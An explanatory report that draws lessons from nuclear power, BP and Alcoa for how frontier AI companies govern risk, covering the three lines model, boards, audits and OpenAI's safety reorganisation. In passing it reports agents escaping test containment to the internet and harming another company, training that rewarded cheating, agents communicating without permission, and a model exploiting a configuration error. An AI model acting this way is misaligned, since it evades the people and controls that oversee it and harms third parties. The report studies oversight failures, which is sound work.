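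Some utilities resisted INPO in its first five years, and its inspectors' warnings did not always work. From December 1984, they reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections and meetings, but the NRC eventually had to order the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Their dismissal is compatible with blame-free learning because they had received warnings for years, which is very different from making an honest slip.

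### Why the utilities listened to INPO

Nuclear utilities insure their property through a company they jointly own. Its staff can see INPO's grades, and it charges the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and as of 2011 none had tried.

The utilities also share liability for harm to the public. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum at $24.7 million a year for each of 95 reactors, or about $2.3 billion a year in total. A company that runs four reactors safely could therefore owe almost $99 million a year for an accident at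 another company's plant.

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it led the utilities to found INPO. It may have contributed, but no accident, including Three Mile Island, has cost enough to require the shared payments. The cancelled plants and the loss of public trust were more immediate concerns. Even an owner who had done nothing wrong could see that another accident at any plant might end the whole industry.

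### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Wallace compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one in 2011. Output rose from 63% of the maximum to 91%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These are large improvements, but every utility had joined INPO, so there were no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

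The NRC tightened its rules over the same period, which could explain much of the fall in emergency shutdowns. Operators also began to refuel every 18 months instead of every 12. If refuelling takes two months, that change alone raises the share of time a reactor can run from 86% (12 ÷ 14) to 90% (18 ÷ 20). Staff gained experience, and the average plant improved because some troubled ones closed.

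Another possible cause is the sale of about half the reactors, mostly around 2000, to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies lost money whenever a plant stopped, so they had a strong reason to prevent problems that could stop one. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these plants with those that still had regulated prices and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman thinks this effect depended on a regulator that could shut unsafe plants. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several data and method problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect. The sales also came too late to explain the improvement before the late 1990s.

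INPO probably contributed, because its inspections targeted the things that improved, but nobody can say how much. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

### BP's good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped into an old drum with an open chimney, shot out of the top and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review by the US Chemical Safety Board, notes that everyone who died was in or near trailers for contractors. BP had put the trailers there so people could get to work easily, and the closest was 121 feet (37 metres) from the unit.

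At the time, the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry's average, according to the blog post *US Agency Says Cost Cutting, Ignored Warnings Caused BP Explosion* (2006). Yet 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. Injury rates mostly count falls, vehicle accidents and other events that hurt one person at a time. A refinery can be good at preventing these, which engineers call "personal safety", and still be bad at preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which they call "process safety".

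In an invented example, a refinery has 20 ordinary injuries a year and a 4% yearly chance of a deadly explosion. Its managers put up handrails and teach people to drive more carefully, and injuries fall by 65%, to seven a year, but an explosion is as likely as before. The chance of five years without one is 82% (0.96^5), so the managers would probably see five years of excellent figures. If they had paid for the handrails by delaying repairs to the pipes, the refinery would have become more dangerous while its figures improved.

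BP measured and rewarded personal safety while cutting costs. It aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of its Texas City refinery was in disrepair. The federal workplace regulator also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. As a result, it carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

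AI companies could easily make a similar mistake. A chatbot's offensive replies are frequent and easy to count, and a company could halve them while its test agents still had an open route to the internet.

### What the Baker Panel asked of the board

The Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent inquiry into how its leaders oversaw safety. BP appointed eleven people under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. One of them was Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. Their instructions were not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event", so they could concentrate on how BP managed its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious weaknesses at all five.

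BP's leaders had thought that a better injury rate meant better process safety. The figures they received also hid differences between refineries, because BP combined the data as it moved up the company. Suppose four refineries each have two overdue inspections and a fifth has 60. The average is about 14, which may not seem alarming, and nobody who sees only the average will know which refinery has the backlog. The board relied on what executives told it, and the panel described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they did.

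BP's headquarters had sent its refineries so many well-meant initiatives that staff were overloaded, and the panel thought this might have made process safety worse.

The panel discussed the chief executive, John Browne, despite its no-blame instructions. According to MarketWatch (2007), it thought he had paid too much attention to environmental issues and concluded that process safety would probably have been better if he had shown comparable leadership on it. The panel admitted that it was judging in hindsight. Still, this seems a fair way for a blame-free review to discuss a leader, because it describes what the leader paid attention to and what probably followed.

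Several of the ten recommendations were for the board. It would set process safety goals with the executives and support those goals through its own decisions. It would receive both leading and lagging indicators, so that it no longer depended on injury rates. For at least five years, it would also employ an independent monitor to report to it annually on BP's progress, and would publish that progress. The monitor was probably the most useful of these measures, since the board's main problem was that it relied on the executives alone to tell it how things were going.

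BP appointed directors to oversee process safety and began to track leaks, fires and overdue inspections. The monitor reported that BP's refineries had met almost all their targets for 2009 on time, although much work remained. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The panel had examined only refineries, so the blowout doesn't show that its recommendations failed where BP applied them. But BP's leaders had apparently not applied the same lessons to drilling, where the company's safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent.

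The Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after Texas City and accepts the action taken on 25 of them. In the remaining one, it asked the workplace regulator to make companies assess how budget cuts, reorganisations and staffing changes affect safety.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Managers who want to show that safety and profit go together often cite Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), the journalist Charles Duhigg recounts that O'Neill talked about injured workers in his first speech to investors. O'Neill required the head of each business unit to report any injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to stop it happening again. To meet that deadline, the heads had to improve communication at every level below them so that they heard about injuries on the factory floor quickly.

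About six months after O'Neill arrived, a machine killed a young worker in Arizona who had climbed over a barrier to clear a jam. O'Neill told the plant's managers and Alcoa's executives that they had killed the man, and called the death a failure of his own leadership. Years later, he dismissed a senior executive who knew that fumes had made workers in Mexico ill but had not reported it. A just culture would also treat the two differently, because the worker had probably taken a shortcut to keep production going, while the executive had withheld information about a known danger from people who needed it.

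Over O'Neill's time at Alcoa, injuries that made someone miss at least a day of work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year to 0.2, a drop of 89%. Duhigg adds that annual profit had grown fivefold by the time O'Neill retired in 2000. The National Academies also cite Alcoa as proof that a company can be both very safe and profitable, and quote O'Neill's remark that safety "should never be a priority. It should be a prerequisite".

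The fall in injuries is impressive, and O'Neill very probably contributed to it, though injury rates were also falling elsewhere in American manufacturing, much more slowly. The profits are much weaker evidence for his approach. Alcoa bought other companies during those years, and American share prices rose roughly fourfold between 1987 and 2000, so many firms with ordinary safety records did well too. People also retell this story because it ended well, and other chief executives may have given similar speeches and achieved nothing.

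Alcoa's famous injury rate is the kind of measure that misled BP. It suited Alcoa, where the main danger was machines and hot metal injuring workers one at a time, but it doesn't measure how likely a plant is to explode. An AI company that copied O'Neill would have to choose a different measure. The 24-hour rule would be easier to copy, for example by requiring the head of each research team to tell the chief executive within a day when an agent has crossed a boundary.

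### What safety-culture surveys can show

Leaders often assess safety culture by surveying their staff. Many surveys use ten traits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, such as whether leaders set an example and whether people can raise concerns without retaliation. Employees rate how far they agree with statements about each trait, and analysts compare the answers across departments or years.

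The FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff in 2023. The survey had more than 80 questions, but each person answered a random 20, two for each trait, so most people finished in under eight minutes. According to the National Academies, 37% replied, up from 30% for a longer survey the year before. The NRC usually gets a response rate of at least 70%.

A low response rate matters because people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer the survey. Suppose 80% of those who answered felt free to report problems. With a 37% response rate, the share among all staff could be from 30% (if nobody else did) to 93% (if everybody else did). With a 70% response rate, the range would be 56% to 86%. The National Academies think the scores are the least important part of assessing a culture, and that a survey is mainly useful for starting conversations about what people meant by their answers.

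The crew of the Deepwater Horizon took such a survey about five weeks before the blowout. The reviewers found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46% of those surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% said there weren't always enough people to work safely. A leader who read only the overall verdict would have felt reassured. The 46% looks ominous in hindsight, but we would need the figures from the other three rigs surveyed to know whether it was unusual.

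A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found that work groups with better survey scores had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39, so the scores could account for about 15% of the differences between groups (0.39²). For individual workers' opinions, the correlation was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2%. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis also found a weak link between scores and accidents, which was reliable only in studies that measured the scores before the accidents.

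These correlations do not prove that a better culture prevents accidents. Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported in 2010 that injuries predicted an organisation's survey scores better than the scores predicted injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their employer lower. Money could also explain part of the link, because a rich company can afford newer equipment and enough staff, which would improve the scores and reduce injuries even if nobody's attitudes changed.

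Experiments are better evidence of cause. In one that Dov Zohar reported in 2002, supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked with workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups, and survey scores rose. Beus and colleagues found that workers' views of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than other parts of the surveys did. Both results suggest that leaders' behaviour matters. But nearly all of this research concerns ordinary injuries, so it could miss the same dangers that BP missed.

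Kroll and colleagues warn that leaders can't simply install a safety culture and expect it to reduce risk predictably. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that decision stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a catastrophe later. NASA's managers, for example, let the shuttle contractor's engineers object to the Challenger launch, but the launch went ahead.

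The US Navy tried to write that decision into its rules after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Under its SUBSAFE programme, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office checks that everyone complies. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. But Kroll and colleagues point to the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, when the programme already existed. The Navy had bypassed it by leaving safety work out of the Scorpion's overhaul to get the submarine back into service sooner.

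### Which of these conditions AI companies share

Nuclear leaders knew that ignoring a dangerous plant would hurt them, even if somebody else owned it, so they were not necessarily more responsible than BP's leaders. Frontier AI developers share few of the conditions that put nuclear leaders in this position.

| Condition | American nuclear utilities | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Common liability | Every reactor owner may have to pay for another's accident | No shared fund, though one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all |
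| Slow technical change | A small number of designs that run for decades | New models every few months |
| Agreed measures | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure and a common grade | Each company chooses its own thresholds and most of its own tests |
| A regulator in reserve | The NRC can shut a plant | No American agency has a similar power to stop training |

Competition is another difference. In 1979, most utilities sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by helping a weak neighbour. AI companies compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers look around for two weeks. The oil spill commission had similar concerns about drilling companies, which also worried that cooperating might break competition law. But the owners of many American reactors have since started selling their electricity in competitive markets, and every utility with a nuclear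 plant still belongs to INPO. Competition may therefore be a bigger obstacle to starting such an organisation than to keeping it going.

Rapid technical change is a serious problem for inspections two years apart, since a developer may replace its models several times between visits. Inspectors could instead check things that change more slowly, such as who answers alerts at night, who may stop a test and whether the company has finished the repairs it promised. It would have been useful to check these at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

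Agreed measures are probably the easiest condition to create. Refiners had no common way to measure process safety in 2005, but by April 2010 they had a standard with four levels of indicator, two of them suitable for nationwide publication. AI companies could start by using the same method to count how often their agents contact systems outside the permitted list. They should avoid having a group that lobbies for them set these measures. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for the oil industry and set its safety standards, and one industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

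It would probably be hard to persuade AI companies to join a body like INPO, since even new nuclear companies have been slow to sign up. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the company knew what oversight the NRC would create. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. That seems risky, because INPO criticised the managers at Peach Bottom for years and they still did not fix the plant until the NRC shut it down.

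## Who answers for risk at the top of AI companies

INPO's inspectors could criticise the managers at Peach Bottom but could not replace them. A company's directors can replace managers, but most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. BP's board had this problem before the Texas City explosion. Banks and many other companies try to solve it with the three lines model, which separates the people who take risks from the people who question those risks and gives the board its own source of information.

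### The three lines model

The first line is the managers who do the company's main work and are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, who help those managers but also challenge them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether everyone else's risk management works, and it reports to the board so that executives cannot filter its findings.

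In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) explained how AI companies could use the three lines of defense model. The model probably originated in banking around 2000, and it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that the big technology companies or AI labs followed it, though the big technology companies had internal auditors.

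Schuett proposes that the researcher who leads a project be responsible for its risks, along with each manager above them, up to a single executive such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against dividing this final responsibility between executives, because each may then feel less responsible. A chief risk officer would run the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and a board committee. Big technology companies would have to teach their internal auditors about AI, while smaller labs would have to hire auditors.

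Schuett thinks companies should generally not use their technical safety, ethics or policy teams as the second line, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. An AI company can therefore employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody responsible for challenging a project's leader.

### One training run, from the researchers to the board

Suppose the invented company wants to train a new agent by letting thousands of copies attempt software tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. The copies are supposed to stay off the internet, but they need to install software, so they have access to a shared server that is connected to it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server like this in 2026.

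| Who | What they should do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Describe what the agents could reach, limit it, and name someone who will stop the run if necessary | Leaves out the server because it has always been there |
| Chief scientist | Accept the remaining risk or demand changes | Has already promised the model for the spring |
| Chief risk officer | Ask how the agents could get out, and insist on a monitor | Knows only what the research lead wrote down |
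| Internal audit | Check earlier runs to see whether the promised monitors were on | Arrives after the damage, or cannot interpret the logs |
| Board committee | Decide whether executives may exceed the company's risk tolerance | Meets four times a year and gets a one-page summary |

If the risk officer wants a monitor in place before a run and the chief scientist doesn't want to wait for one, management decides under the usual version of the governance model. The risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and tell the board committee, but the run might finish before the committee next meets. The company could give the risk officer the right to hold a run until the chief executive has answered the objection in writing. The chief executive could still approve the run, but would have to do so knowing about the objection.

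Stopping a run should be much easier than starting one, because an unnecessary pause usually does far less harm than an incident. Several people should have to agree before a run starts, but one engineer on duty at night should be able to stop it.

The auditors' role is the easiest to underrate. Suppose 10 of a company's 200 runs last year lacked a required monitor. Auditors who checked 20 runs at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. From one such finding, the board would learn that the rule wasn't always followed, which perhaps no executive had known.

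Critics say that the model can create a false sense of security. As one study of banks put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Extra checks also add less protection than they appear to if they all rely on the same information. Suppose the research lead, the risk officer and the auditor would each overlook one dangerous run in five. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of dangerous runs would get past all three (0.2³). But if the lead's description omits the crucial fact in one dangerous run in ten, and the others rely on that description, at least 10% will get through.

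Schuett also lists weaknesses in how companies have used the model. Managers earn more from profits than from avoiding risks, and risk staff may lack the independence or expertise to challenge them. Lack of expertise could be a serious problem in an AI company, because the people who best understand a new AI system are usually the ones who want to train it.

There are no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of other units did. But they may simply have felt safer after an audit, whether or not their risks had fallen. The case for the model therefore rests on an argument that seems good. If nobody has the job of looking for a gap between two teams, each team can easily assume that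 the other is covering it.

### Who decides at four companies

The large developers have created some of these roles under other names. *All the lab's AI safety plans* compared the arrangements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, and Microsoft published a framework that year. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its row describes the earlier arrangement.

| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | What reaches the board |
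|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders | The chief executive or someone they appoint | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Anthropic (2025) | Internal teams, which write reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of a decision before it takes effect |
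| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, which draw up a response plan | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Alphabet's board oversees risk in general |
| Microsoft | Internal teams, which test models and recommend conditions for release | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The framework comes under internal audit and board oversight |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. This gives the trust strong indirect power, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a training run. The Responsible Scaling Officer's job is to make sure the company follows its own safety policy. If the officer and the chief executive have to agree on a decision, the officer has something close to a veto.

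At OpenAI, by contrast, the assessors only advise. According to OpenAI, its leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. This makes it easy to see who is responsible for a decision, but it also makes the group's independence very important, and a group of company leaders may include people who want the release to go ahead. Google DeepMind spreads the decision over councils, which probably bring more knowledge to it but make it harder to say afterwards who accepted the risk. Microsoft is the only one of the four whose safety framework explicitly gives internal audit a role.

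Like the capability thresholds, all four arrangements mostly leave out routine tests, so OpenAI could run its July 2026 tests without asking its top decision-makers. It applied fewer safeguards in those tests than in its public products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce these attempts more than a hundredfold. A chief risk officer might have asked why the models most capable of hacking had the fewest safeguards.

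OpenAI has since added more decision points. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A system called Control Room can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and does so automatically if Control Room itself fails. That solves the technical part of stopping, but someone still has to give the instruction, and reviews between stages could miss a dangerous change made during a stage.

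### What OpenAI's board committee could see

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI made it independent of management in 2024 and gave it the power to delay a release. After the Hugging Face incident, as executives at other AI companies called for more details, OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

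The committee was therefore overseeing the inquiry within days. It is much less clear what the committee could have known beforehand. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware" by what their agent had done. Directors who depend on those officials could hardly have known more. The two employees who had warned about missing monitors wrote to executives, and outsiders don't know whether anyone passed the warning to the committee. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August doesn't mention the committee.

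Internal auditors would have been useful here because they don't have to wait for a warning. They could have compared a list of all tests that gave models tools with a list of tests that had monitoring, and reported the unmonitored ones to the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, devotes about half a page to responsibility for risk and mentions legal and compliance reviews there, but not internal audit.

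The same framework divides responsibility by region. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with California's law, and the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. Those directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but it is harder to imagine them stopping a training run in the United States, where most of the danger in July arose.

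OpenAI's leaders accepted significant delays after the incident. They paused some training in August and stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. They also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards.

The September pause is the more encouraging of the two. In July the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before responders began to stop the tests, and another company had already been harmed. In September a monitor raised the alarm, and the pause covered training and evaluation of all the most capable models. The pause still came after a model had found a way out, so it is evidence of better detection and a greater willingness to stop, but weaker evidence about whether leaders would refuse to start a risky run.

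### The break-up of the Preparedness team

OpenAI changed its safety organisation twice that summer. In early July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in, so this change can't have been a response to it.

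The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the company had not disbanded the team and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects separately, so the disagreement is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

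The change may have weakened oversight. When one team assesses every catastrophic risk, it can notice problems that fall between subjects, and everybody knows whom to ask after a failure. The Hugging Face incident was such a problem. It began in a test of hacking, but its causes included training that rewarded cheating, agents that learned to communicate without permission, and monitoring that nobody had switched on. A cybersecurity specialist looking only at whether the model could hack might have been satisfied with the test. The timing also looks bad, because OpenAI had just learned about the incident. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team, left in 2024 and now works for a competitor, Anthropic, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

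The Next Web also gives the opposite reading. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and its members may understand a model less well than the engineers who build it. Moving the analysts next to the engineers gives them better information and lets them object earlier. Security departments have often made a similar change. The August slowdown came after the change, so the change at least did not prevent OpenAI from acting.

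Both readings could be right, because working close to researchers helps analysts know more but may make them less willing to object. In the three lines model, people who help researchers can sit with them, but at least one person who challenges them should have a different boss. The July merger matters more here than the Preparedness team. If the head of safety reports to the vice-president who has to deliver new models, someone with a strong interest in continuing will settle any serious disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group might correct this, but only if its members depend less on that vice-president.

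Turnover makes responsibility even harder to trace, because a new leader may not know which promises their predecessor made after the last incident. Dylan Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Within three months of its publication, the head of Safety Systems had left the company and the head of Preparedness had a different job.

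The Next Web proposes a practical test of whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI described the September pause in its own document of 18 November, so it seems to have passed, though rather late. But the test doesn't show who decided to pause. It would be more informative to know whether a safety leader has asked for a pause that research leaders opposed, and what happened next.

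### Staff accounts of pressure to ship

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken", and repeated this a week later in an NPR interview, according to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that frontier labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant.

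His main argument concerns "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The first claim is hard to deny, but aviation also learned from failures, and a company that never released anything would learn very little. His argument therefore depends on the claim that the failures grow.

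Suppose each new generation of models causes half as many failures as the last, but each failure does three times as much harm. Total harm then rises by 50% per generation and is about five times as high after four (1.5⁴). A leader who watched only the number of failures would see a 94% fall and might reasonably think the method was working. If each failure did only one and a half times as much harm, total harm would fall, and iterative deployment would be a sensible policy. Nobody has good enough figures to tell which case is closer to the truth, but the change from a flattering chatbot in 2025 to a break-in at another company in 2026 gives some support to Robinson.

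OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could also point to the two pauses and the model it held back, all of which slowed it relative to competitors. Robinson's essay gives the judgement of one person who chose to leave, and contented colleagues had no reason to write one. But few people had a better view of how the company prepared its launches, and his account agrees with that of the two employees who were told that testing had to be done as fast as possible.

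Robinson mentioned that, after three and a half years, he was among the longest-serving employees. This is partly due to rapid growth and doesn't mean that people are unhappy. But it implies that most staff joined after the sycophantic update of April 2025 or not long before it, so they will know its lessons only if someone wrote them down and makes new people read them.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no reported connection to Robinson's resignation. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, but other employees can't see the evidence, and some may conclude that speaking out about safety is risky. OpenAI now gives employees a legitimate way to flag incidents for possible public disclosure, though the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders, settles any disagreements.

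### What outsiders ask of leaders, and what is binding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter asks companies to assign responsibility in a way that closely follows the three lines model. A company can presume that it complies if it meets these conditions:

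- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the most serious risks.
- The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create.
- At least one other executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the management of risk.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements work.

The condition about a separate executive affects OpenAI's merger because a vice-president in charge of both research and safety could not fill that role. OpenAI would have to give it to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. A company may also depart from these conditions if it can show that another arrangement is suitable, which leaves room for argument.

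Companies that sign also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the Code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and pay and promotion do not reward excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys also find that staff feel able to raise concerns, and the company acts on what they report. These are reasonable signs, but the surveys have the same weaknesses as those in nuclear power and aviation, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a culture is unhealthy. Incentives are easier to check, since an inspector could ask whether anyone who delayed a launch has since been promoted.

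The White House has asked for something similar more quickly. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to a Reuters report of 3 December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

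The order of these dates is a little odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit them against. The auditors could use the time to learn how each company works. But a company might choose an auditor whose methods suit it and then argue for standards that match those methods.

| Demand | Is it binding? | What can happen to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
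| EU AI Act | Yes | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signing helps a company show that it obeys the Act | It has to prove in another way that it complies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes; large developers must publish a safety framework, including their internal governance, and follow it | A penalty of up to $1 million for each violation |
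| White House Accord | No | Bad publicity, and perhaps stricter rules later |

California's law can turn a company's own promises into duties. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU Code, and commits to publishing any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. This discourages a company from quietly dropping a safeguard. It may also encourage companies to promise less, since a half-page statement of who is responsible for risk is difficult to violate.

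### Outside assessments of safety practice

Several outside groups grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other hazardous industries. The results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%.

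These grades are useful for comparing promises, and they make it embarrassing for a company to have no framework at all. They rely mostly on published documents and what companies choose to tell the assessors, so the assessors may not learn that a company with an excellent monitoring policy has left its monitors off. OpenAI received its C+ about seven months before the Hugging Face incident, and the assessors had no way to discover that some of its tests would run without monitoring.

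In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which auditors would see a company's confidential material, including records of decisions, and interview its staff. They would examine the whole company, because even a model it never releases can cause harm. They would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices are good enough.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly judge individual systems. This is the highest level anyone reaches at present, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, with more access for auditors and a fuller look at the organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Nobody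 yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

Audit findings would also expire when the underlying facts changed. A favourable June 2026 report on OpenAI's safety organisation would have been out of date by mid-July, after that organisation merged with research. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters like governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release, and automatic monitoring of things that change daily. The board would receive the full report even if the public saw a shortened one, which would give directors a source of information other than the executives.

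Schuett supports outside audits but thinks they cannot replace internal ones. Outside auditors may lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and they usually see the company at only one point in time. Continuous monitoring would solve the last problem, but probably not the other two. But internal auditors work for the company they audit, and studies in other industries have found that some sided with the managers they were meant to check.

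Outside auditors can become dependent too if the company chooses and pays them. An auditor who expects to lose a client after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to examine the costs carefully, though people with experience of this work are also the most likely to know what access it needs.

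The supply of auditors may be the most immediate difficulty. Brundage and colleagues warn that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality, or audits will turn into box-ticking. Under the White House timetable, six companies have to find auditors by the end of December 2026. The field is small, and many of its experts have worked for one of those companies or would like to.

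## Disclosure, outside investigation and legal liability

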